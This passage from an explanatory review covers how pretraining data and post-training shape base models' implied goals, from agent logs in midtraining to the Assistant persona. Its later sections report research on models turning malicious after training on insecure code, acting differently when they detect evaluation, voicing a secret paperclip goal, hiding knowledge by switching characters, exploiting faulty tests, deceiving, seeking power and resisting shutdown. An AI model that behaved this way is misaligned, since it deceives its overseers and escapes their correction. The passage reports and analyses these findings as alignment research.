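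The number of copies of a text in a raw crawl is one rough signal of readers' approval, though a weak one, since many copies come from repeated crawls of one site. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that documents with more duplicates tend to be of higher quality, and acknowledge that removing the copies discards this information. They later repeat documents according to the classifier's score, so the number of times a passage appears in the training data depends more on what the developers wanted than on what readers liked.

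### Whether the text is random

Pretraining text is selected, not random, even though most of it is not a record of skilled action. People choose what to write down and what to publish. They are more likely to publish a recipe that worked than one that didn't, and few people describe an uneventful drive to work. Developers then discard almost everything the crawler found and train more than once on the text they consider best.

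This selection probably favours competent behaviour to some extent. Both filters in Wettig and colleagues' study increase the share of tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, and reduce spam. Developers who collect code changes select for competence more directly. *daVinci-Dev* uses only changes that a project's maintainers accepted, and Singhal and colleagues take theirs from repositories that at least ten people have starred.

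But a text filter scores the writing, not the decision it describes. A clear, thoughtful essay by an investor who lost everything would score well with either filter, and a grandmaster's bare list of moves might score badly. The filters also favour different kinds of text. Comment sections make up 8.3% of the corpus, 4.4% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 12.4% after the DCLM filter. Wettig and colleagues found that the best mixture of training text differs between benchmarks. The best mixture for one general knowledge exam contained 6.4 times as much science and technology as the original corpus. The best mixture for a test of common sense contained half as much science and technology as the original corpus, but 5.7 times as many tutorials.

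A corpus selected for success, such as one containing only code changes that maintainers accepted, has few examples of people noticing a bad approach and abandoning it. A model trained on it might learn what good finished work looks like but not how to recover from a mistake, a skill it needs when it continues from its own output.

Wettig and colleagues also measured how well their one-billion-parameter models predicted unfiltered web text. The model trained on unfiltered text had a loss of 2.49 nats per token, compared with 2.69 after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 2.64 after the DCLM filter. But both filtered models averaged higher across nine standard tests, at 54.2% and 55.1% against 51.6%. Developers accept a model that is worse at predicting what people write on the web because it is more useful. A reward inferred from such a model therefore partly reflects the developers' taste.

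### Text that people did not write alone

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran AI-detection software on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. Such software makes many errors, so they used labelled examples and pages from before 2022 to estimate the error rates and correct for them.

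The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small-business sites and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most connected. It was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones, and higher in English than in other languages.

These figures are for raw pages, and they include pages that a person wrote and a model only revised. The share of AI text in a training corpus could be quite different. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls that end in December 2024. The growth rates above imply a share of about 11% at that time, and earlier crawls contain much less, so the share in Dolma 3's web text should be well below 11%. A corpus built mainly from recent crawls would have a higher share. Quality filters could lower or raise it. They remove many low-quality pages from obscure sites, but a classifier trained on conversations with AI assistants may also give higher scores to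 pages that sound like an assistant.

Most AI-written web text adds little to the record of action, since an article by a language model is a finished product. But it does change whose habits a base model learns. Some writers suspect that recent base models behave a little like assistants before any post-training because so many assistants' answers are now online.

### Synthetic reasoning

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the dataset is smaller and much more selective. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes one such stage, which uses strictly filtered web pages and specialised data, much of it synthetic, meaning written by a language model or another program.

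Ettinger and colleagues went further for Olmo 3, drawing about 58% of the 100 billion tokens in its midtraining mixture from sources they label synthetic. These include 19 billion tokens of mathematics, 14 billion of questions and answers, 10 billion of rewritten Python code and 6 billion of instructions with responses. Another 8.3 billion are "thinking traces", in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. These traces make up only about 0.14% of the tokens that the base model sees in pretraining and midtraining together. But they note that structured task data tends to have an outsized effect on test results, which is one reason they save it for the end.

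The thinking traces supply what chess games and finished programs lack. Some involve debugging a program or working backwards from an answer to the problem. For another set, the developers kept only traces whose final answer a program had confirmed, so every trace is known to end in success. Some synthetic data doesn't add to the record of action. To make 5.9 billion tokens of practice questions, the developers had GPT-4o mini rewrite Reddit posts and replies as multiple-choice items. The questions keep only the facts from these exchanges and lose the record of one person responding to another.

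### Agent logs

An agent log records a language model using tools, such as a search engine or a command line, to work on a task. It contains the task, the model's reasoning, and each command with its result. It can contain all five elements, except for options the model never mentions. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA report that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no such material, and they give NVIDIA's own corpus as an example.

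Developers began adding records of actions in midtraining. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) trained a research agent on a mixture that included records of past searches, the pages they returned, and logs of mixed quality discarded during earlier rounds of post-training. The table gives quantities for several coding models. Most of these figures come from Singhal and colleagues' review of other developers' reports.

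| Model | Midtraining tokens | Records of software work |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Dev | about 150 billion | code changes, sequences of saved edits and synthetic agent interactions |
| daVinci-Dev | 73 billion | 68.6 billion reconstructed from code changes, 3.1 billion from agents' real runs |
| GLM-5 | about 1.55 trillion | 160 billion from about 10 million pairs of a reported problem and the change that fixed it |
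| Qwen3-Coder-Next | trillions | 600 billion from whole repositories, plus code changes and agent logs |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 500 billion | 205 billion from proposed code changes, 50 billion from agent logs |

These categories differ a lot in how much they record. *daVinci-Dev* reconstructs 68.6 billion tokens from finished changes. A program finds which files each change affected and presents them as the files the developer looked at. A language model then writes a summary of the change and clearer messages for each edit, which stand in for the reasoning. The result looks like a complete sequence, but the developer in it opens only relevant files and never follows a false lead. The 3.1 billion tokens from real runs include actual error messages and failed attempts. This makes them more valuable per token as records of action, but they are harder to produce because each run needs a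 working copy of the software.

Singhal and colleagues give the most detailed account. Their agent logs come from over a million runs with about 30 million tool calls. A typical log has somewhat under 40,000 tokens, compared with about 840 for the average web page in Dolma 3's pool. They removed logs in which the agent looked up the solution, left the task unfinished or kept rereading the same files, and they saved the best logs for post-training. During midtraining, the loss covers only the agent's words and commands, while the tools' responses serve as context, so the model learns what an agent does after seeing an error message without having to predict the message.

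Logs are still only 10% of that mixture. Singhal and colleagues kept the share low because too much data of this kind can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. They added 6 billion tokens of build and system logs because code changes don't show how the software responded.

The most complete action sequences in these corpora therefore record the behaviour of language models. Those models had usually been through post-training, so a new model trained on their logs can pick up habits shaped by reward, even though it is only learning to predict tokens. The presence of these logs also makes "base model" a less precise term than it was. A model released under that name in 2026 may have been trained on a million agent logs, whereas one from 2020 would have seen very few or none.

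### What developers do not disclose

All the detailed figures above come from developers who chose to publish them. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, come without their pretraining or midtraining data. Singhal and colleagues find that technical reports describe midtraining in general terms but rarely explain how developers built, filtered or weighted the data. Wettig and colleagues cite a method outsiders can use to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in a private corpus from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens. This method might distinguish code from English but could hardly tell agent logs from manuals.

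This limits how far we can generalise. Open web corpora contain few complete action sequences, and there is no obvious reason to expect many more in another crawl of the same web. But a company with a popular coding agent could collect far more logs than Singhal and colleagues had, along with signs of whether users kept the results. Outsiders can't tell how much of this material such companies train on, or at which stage.

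## Predicting many authors with different goals

Even a corpus made up entirely of complete action sequences would have many authors with different goals. If each author were roughly rational, making soft-optimal choices for some fixed goal, a model that predicts all of them still need not be rational itself. Its prediction is an average of their policies, weighted by how likely each author is to be writing, and the weights change as the text provides more evidence about its author.

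### Two authors and two options

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally likely to have written a document that consists of repeated choices between A and B. Anna chooses A 90% of the time and Ben chooses it 10% of the time. The best possible prediction is

$$P(A \mid \text{text}) = \sum_i P(\text{author } i \mid \text{text})\;\pi_i(A \mid \text{text}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of author $i$. Before the first choice, the probability of A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the first choice turns out to be A, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Anna is writing from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the next choice is A then becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The last column of the table gives the extra reward for A that would lead a soft-optimal agent with $\alpha = 1$ to choose A with the same probability.

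| Text so far | Probability that Anna is writing | Probability that A comes next | Extra reward for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| A A | 0.988 | 0.890 | 2.09 |
| A A A | 0.999 | 0.899 | 2.19 |
| A B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Anna's choices correspond to an extra reward of 2.20 for A at every step, and Ben's to −2.20. The model's figure starts at 0, rises towards Anna's, and falls back to 0 if a B follows the first A. No fixed reward for A and B produces this pattern, because an agent with a fixed reward would choose the same way regardless of earlier choices. The implied reward fits only because it gives A a reward that depends on those choices.

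After three As, though, the model's probabilities are almost the same as Anna's. Someone who saw only the later part of a long document could predict the model well by assuming it had a single fixed goal. This also happens when the model generates the document, because it treats its own tokens as evidence about the author. If the first token it samples is B, it will probably go on to write like Ben.

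Averaging can also produce preferences that no author has. Suppose three equally likely authors rank three paintings from best to worst. The first ranks them Monet, Goya, Klee, the second ranks them Goya, Klee, Monet, and the third ranks them Klee, Monet, Goya. If a model of these authors is asked about each pair in a separate prompt, it gives a probability of 2/3 to preferring the Monet to the Goya, the Goya to the Klee, and the Klee to the Monet. These preferences are circular, although each author's are consistent. If all three questions come in one document, the model's answers are consistent too, because the first two reveal which author is answering.

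Mazeika and colleagues found very few such cycles in the largest models they tested, so those models aren't averaging over people who disagree in this way. Most writers may broadly agree about the outcomes in that test, or post-training may have given nearly all the weight to one character.

### Working out who is writing

A model can make these predictions only if it can tell what kind of author is writing. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer rough versions of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions from the text so far, and that these inferences affect what the models write next.

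Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single unidentified author. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles. The articles it generated were split almost evenly between the three types of author (31%, 33% and 36%). A probe on the model's hidden state at the fifth token correctly identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the hidden state to its average value for one of the consistent types, the model wrote as that type 89% of the time.

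He also describes an experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single number in the model's hidden state separated positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that number.

Both experiments used small models of an older design, and inferring an author's attitude is very different from inferring a goal. The encyclopedia's authors only state their beliefs, and a reviewer needs little planning to criticise a pair of trousers. Larger models, too, sometimes produce text that no author with one set of beliefs would write. Andreas quotes a passage from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died but whose mother always made it for them in childhood.

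### A rule that produces characters

Andreas says that the encyclopedia model as a whole is clearly not an agent, because its beliefs differ from one sample to the next. The pseudonymous writer janus made a broader version of this argument in the 2022 essay "Simulators". A law of physics applies equally to a rock and to a person with plans, and nobody thinks the law has the person's goals. A language model is similarly a rule for getting from the text so far to the next token. Applied repeatedly, it can produce the words of a scheming character or a table of tide times. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, janus writes that GPT does not seem to be a roleplayer, "only that it roleplays". An actor exists apart from the role, and janus wanted a word that didn't imply this about GPT.

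In *janus simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the difference between such a rule and an agent. A person who had to predict a manuscript's text as accurately as possible might call the librarian at Oxford and ask what is in it. GPT doesn't consider doing this, even though a chatbot could probably explain how to call a librarian. Alexander expects this to remain true however good the models become. The example alone can't support that stronger claim, because training on fixed text gives a model no way to call anyone.

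Critics object that the word "simulator" suggests the wrong process. A hash function easily turns a phrase into a string of apparently random characters, called a hash, but recovering a long phrase from its hash is practically impossible. Suppose some web pages give a hash followed by its phrase. The author of such a page picks the phrase first and computes the hash from it. A language model generating the page from left to right would write random characters, fail to find a phrase that matches them, and write an unrelated one. It could avoid this by choosing a phrase in advance, but training wouldn't teach it to, because choosing its own phrase wouldn't help it predict a hash computed from somebody else's.

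The generated page therefore looks right but couldn't have come from the process that produced the real ones. Defenders of the simulator view can reply that their view is about how the text develops as someone samples from the model, not about whether the network contains a working copy of the author. On this reading the objection weakens the view only slightly, but we also learn less from the view, because it describes what we get by sampling from a good predictor and leaves open whether any particular network also contains something with goals of its own.

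### When predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) draws a different lesson from the same asymmetry. A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "2021, 43, 47". The author only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 2021 to predict 43. If there are 1,000 equally likely candidates for the first prime, a model that can't factor has a loss of 6.9 nats there, while one that can has a loss of 0. If the primes are large enough, no human can do the factoring.

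Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist can run an experiment and report the result, but a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict one token at a time. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Anyone can make up the words "ringa mongo", but someone who has heard only "ringa" and gives "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next must understand the speaker extremely well. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task can reward intelligence beyond that of the people who wrote the text.

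Several commenters accept this conclusion but reject Yudkowsky's argument for it. He writes that the training task is harder than being an actual human. They reply that the comparison makes little sense, because there is also no limit to how much better people could be at the things they try to do. Others add that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss that a network of limited size will reach. Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, on which the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

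The modest reading is correct, but an incentive to learn a skill matters only if training can produce that skill. A network that has learned half of a factoring method might predict the primes no better than one that has learned none of it, and training would then have nothing to reinforce. Commenters also point out that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument is about what they are trained to do. A network could do that without containing anything like a single mind that studies its authors.

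Predicting well also differs from acting well. Yudkowsky gives the example of an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his errors. She will make those errors when she plays him, even though she might never make them herself. A base model could likewise represent the best move in a chess position and still give most of its probability to the blunder that the player was about to make. Someone who wants the model to play better than the players in its training data has to change how they sample from it, prompt it or train it.

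### Outplaying the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a change in sampling is enough. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the chess website Lichess, including only players up to a certain rating. The models received each game as a string of characters, without a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling program favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token.

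At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in their setting for a model to outperform the best player it learned from. If every player is equally likely to have made any given move, a model that has learned the data perfectly plays each move with the players' average probability. Its average result is then the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's.

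Sampling at low temperature turns the average into a majority vote. Suppose one player blunders in openings, another in endgames and a third when under attack, and each plays well otherwise. If the three kinds of position are equally common, each player finds a good move two thirds of the time, and so does a model that is trained on their games and samples at temperature 1. But two of the three players find the good move in any one position, so a model that always picks the most likely move plays well in all three kinds. Zhang and colleagues show that training on a single player is enough to get this improvement if his blunders are random, because no single blunder will then be as common as the right move.

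The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. A model of the beginners in the earlier chess commentary, sampled at a temperature near 0, would fall into the trap every time. A model could also play worse because it works out who is playing. If the opening moves reveal that the player is the one who blunders in endgames, an accurate model will give a high probability to an endgame blunder.

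The measured gains in each position were small. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games that the 1000-rated model played at low temperature.

| Sampling temperature | Average chance of winning | Share of moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
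| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. We would expect this if weak players play reasonably well until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data was less diverse. In common positions, players in the higher-rated datasets chose from a narrower range of moves. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player also lacks some of a 2000 player's knowledge. The diversity explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets that differ in average skill as well as in diversity. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

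In their proof that low temperature is necessary, they assume that every expert is equally likely to write about everything, and they note that the result may not hold otherwise. Suppose a doctor writes only about illness and a mechanic only about cars. A model of both could sample at temperature 1 and still beat either of them on a mixed set of questions, because the topic of each question determines whose knowledge the model uses. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The chess result is an example of denoising. In experiments with simulated experts, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

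None of this requires the chess model to have winning as a goal. At low temperature, the goal "White wins" would predict its moves for White better than at temperature 1, so the model would look more goal-directed by the behavioural measures above. But only the sampling program would have changed, not the network.

### How rational the inferred people are

The people a model infers may also differ from the people who wrote the text. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five post-trained models to predict human choices between gambles. A choice might be between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each of the 9,831 problems. The study used expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability, as its standard of rationality.

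The table gives the correlation of each model's predictions with what people chose and with what a person maximising expected value would choose. In each cell, the first number is for direct answers and the second is for answers after written reasoning.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.18 / 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.34 / 0.80 |
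| Claude 3 Opus | not tested / 0.58 | not tested / 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.28 / 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. After reasoning, every model predicted more rational choices than people had made, and the larger models overestimated people's rationality the most. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to the humans' choices.

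Without written reasoning, the predictions were noisy, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. So the assumption of rationality may come partly from the reasoning. A model that has just worked out the expected value of both gambles may report the better one. After reasoning, answers to a given problem were also nearly always the same, whereas people disagree. For three of the four models tested both ways, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices but also increased the average squared error. When asked what proportion of people would choose each gamble, the models made only slightly less rational predictions, so the lack of variation can't be the whole explanation.

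Liu and colleagues suggest that training text is partly responsible, because people edit mistakes and bad arguments out of what they publish. Much text also describes what someone ought to choose without recording what anyone did. But all the models had been through post-training, which favours correct answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training text from that of post-training.

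In another test, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what a person wanted from what the person chose. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Earlier psychological research had found that people assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. The models may therefore have learned how people explain behaviour better than how people behave. If so, the characters in their output will tend to look more like consistent maximisers than the people who wrote the training data were.

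### The assistant as one of the characters

Post-training takes a model that can write as many characters and makes one of them the default. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, call this character the Assistant. They argue that post-training mostly refines the model's picture of the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits explain most of what a chatbot does. They credit the idea to Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), among others. On this view, we can reasonably ask what the Assistant wants, just as we can with Hamlet, but the network that plays the role may want nothing.

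Their best evidence is that the effects of training in one area can spread to others. Researchers have found that a model trained to insert security flaws into code may also say that it wants to harm people. The two behaviours have no obvious link, except that someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too. If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the effect largely disappears, because someone who supplies it on request need not be malicious. Wang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o after training that made it broadly harmful, and found that the internal feature that most strongly controlled the change was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

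This is the same calculation as in the Anna and Ben example, but with more detailed characters. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and the model updates on that evidence. In the simplest version of this view, post-training does nothing else, so the finished model is still a pure predictor with different weights on its characters.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against this simplest version. They wrote a user's message to Claude Sonnet 4.5 offering two tasks, one the model tends to prefer and one it strongly avoids, such as planning to poison a city's water. The message said a coin flip would decide between them and stopped just before the result. Continuing the user's text, the model in one case assigned 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model behind Sonnet 4.5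 typically assigned about 50% to each side.

The base model's answer is what we would expect from a system that predicts coin flips without preferring any outcome. This is some of the more direct evidence that pretraining alone doesn't give a model preferences about the events in its text, though it covers only one kind of event in one model. After post-training, the prediction leaned towards the outcome the Assistant would like, even though the Assistant wasn't the one speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired preferences, that the Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters, or that the model may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way.

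They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, the network is neutral, like the law of physics in janus's comparison, and only the characters have goals. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to seem ignorant of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play someone who knows about them and lies. Or it could normally play Alice, who knows about them, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. Neither Alice nor Bob lies, but switching between them hides what the model knows, so a mixture of characters can serve a purpose that none of them has.

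The main argument for expecting most agency to come from characters is that pretraining has already built mechanisms for modelling people who pursue goals, and further training tends to reuse them. But programs have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning without any human examples, so agency can arise without characters to copy. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger amounts of post-training could weaken their account.

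The account also has some of the flexibility that makes the implied reward uninformative. When Claude Haiku 4.5 says that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then immediately retracts this, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying and failing to play a consistent character. An explanation that attributes human-like behaviour to playing the character well and strange behaviour to playing it badly is hard to refute. The account's predictions about how the effects of training spread are much easier to test, and so far they have done well.

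### Text about AI

When a model plays an AI, its behaviour depends partly on how AI systems are described in its corpus. Suppose human programmers in the corpus who notice a faulty test exploit it 2% of the time, while AI characters do so 40% of the time. An accurate base model would then exploit such tests 20 times as often when the text describes the programmer as an AI. It would be playing the part of a reward-seeker, and would mostly stop if the text described the programmer as human.

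Marks and colleagues give an example of a model borrowing from stories in this way. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and nothing in Anthropic's training would plausibly encourage that goal.

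Training on statements about an AI can change its behaviour, even without examples of that behaviour to copy. Marks and colleagues cite Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no German answers. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it writes a certain style of code only during evaluations, and it began to do so when it could tell it was being evaluated.

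In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model saw the ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Two more models saw the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction. For one of these models, the synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving as their developers intended in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they showed AI systems deceiving people, seeking power or resisting shutdown.

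They then put each model in the position of an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, meaning one that served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, drawn from articles and similar sources, but not those in another 1,503, drawn from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

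| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% may therefore reflect near-random guessing more than any tendency to misbehave, and the rise to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples do harm. The rise also didn't appear on the textbook questions. The fall to 9% is too large for guessing to explain, and the fall to 6% on questions that the documents didn't cover suggests that the model learned something general about how AI systems behave. Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered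 model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. The effect of the good examples lasted through this. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because exposure to bad behaviour made it easier for post-training to remove. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI late in training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. In one comparison, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was 15.2% when the documents appeared only in the last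 1% of base-model training, and 13.2% when about ten times as many were spread over the whole of it.

The models trained on the good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. The good examples also failed to prevent the kind of widespread misbehaviour that training on insecure code can cause. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

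The questions cover deception, power-seeking, flattery and deliberate underperformance, but the published results don't isolate reward-seeking. Pretraining text includes technical papers on AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards, so the same mechanism could plausibly make a model cast as an AI more likely to exploit such flaws. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out either. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a model would have the clearest opportunity to learn to seek reward for its own sake.

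## Training on complete action sequences

Suppose a developer replaced most of the web text in a model's training data with complete records of skilled work, showing what people observed, considered and did, and what resulted. Training a model to predict these records would be behaviour cloning in the ordinary sense, because the model would learn to copy a demonstrator's action in each situation. The model could still have trouble with long tasks, with outcomes that depended on luck, and with facts that only the demonstrator knew. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs ran into these problems first and have worked out which ones better data can fix.

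### Small errors in long sequences

Skilled people rarely make mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of recovering from one. A program that copies a skilled driver may drift towards the kerb and reach a position the driver was never in, where it is more likely to make another error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the problem arises because an imitator's earlier actions determine its later situations, whereas ordinary learning theory assumes that a learner's predictions don't affect which examples it sees next.

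*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates how much a learner loses when it cannot recover from errors. Suppose the learner makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, and loses one point per step from its first error onward. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the learner then loses $H-t+1$ points. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If the learner recovered immediately after each error, its expected losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2 points. The paper also proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this growth with the square of the length, even if it can consult the expert during training.

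Consulting the expert does help when errors are recoverable. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those answers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines recoverability by the most return the learner can lose through a single wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. Missing a motorway exit is recoverable because the driver loses only a few minutes, but dropping a vase is not, because nobody can undo it.

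Foster and colleagues also show that ordinary imitation can do better than the older analysis suggests. That analysis starts from the average share of steps on which the learner is wrong. They use the log loss, which is also the loss for next-token prediction, to limit the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a sequence. If that chance is 1%, the learner loses at most 1% of the largest possible return, whether the sequence has 100 steps or 10,000. For a given chance of departing, the limit on lost return grows only in proportion to length when every step can earn a point, and stays constant when the total return has a fixed maximum.

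This result assumes that the expert never acts randomly, that the learner can represent the expert exactly, and that one policy covers every step (as in a transformer). In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the sequence. A simplified experiment on language generation gave broadly similar but less clear results. If the expert does act randomly, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the length in the worst case, unless a condition similar to recoverability holds. People who write web text are unpredictable, and no network represents them all exactly. So errors need not compound when a language model imitates people, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they won't.

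### Asking for a high return

Behaviour cloning imitates bad sequences as readily as good ones. If the records include outcomes, a developer can label each sequence with its return and later ask the model for a sequence with a high return. Researchers call this return conditioning. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) is the best-known version.

Before each state and action in a recorded sequence, Chen and colleagues insert the sum of the rewards still to come. If a short game gives rewards of 3, 0 and 2, the labels are 5, 2 and 2. The model learns to predict each action from the labels and states so far and the earlier actions. To play a new game, the user supplies a starting state and a target return. The model picks an action, the program subtracts any reward from the target, and the process repeats until the game ends. (Chess databases usually print the result above the moves,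 so some ordinary pretraining text already has such labels.)

"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" begins with an example in which a model is trained on random walks between points on a map, with a reward of −1 for each step. When prompted with the highest possible return, the model finds shortest paths, although nobody demonstrated how to find one.

They then tested the method on Atari games, using 500,000 steps from the record of another program's training, 1% of the total. The table compares the method with behaviour cloning and CQL, a conventional reinforcement learning method that estimates Q-values from fixed data. A random player scores 0 and a professional human player 100.

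| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On nine tasks with simulated walking and running bodies, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. Return labels helped most where the data was uneven. On data from the learning history of a half-trained runner, Decision Transformer scored 36.6 and behaviour cloning 4.3. But when data was plentiful, cloning only the sequences with the highest returns often worked about as well as Decision Transformer, so much of the benefit may come from ignoring low-return sequences.

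A perfectly trained return-conditioned model chooses action $a$ in state $s$, given target $R$, with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}.$$

The first factor is the probability that the people or programs in the data took the action. The fraction raises that probability if the action led to a return of $R$ more often than usual. The model therefore reweights recorded behaviour and can't choose an action that none of them took in that state. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula with a separate target for each of several objectives.

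The formula treats all targets alike. A model trained on chess games with their results will play to lose if the user asks for a loss, whereas a reward-seeker would try for a high return whatever the user asked for. The model therefore has no preference of its own for high returns, and it is goal-directed only once someone supplies a target.

### When asking works

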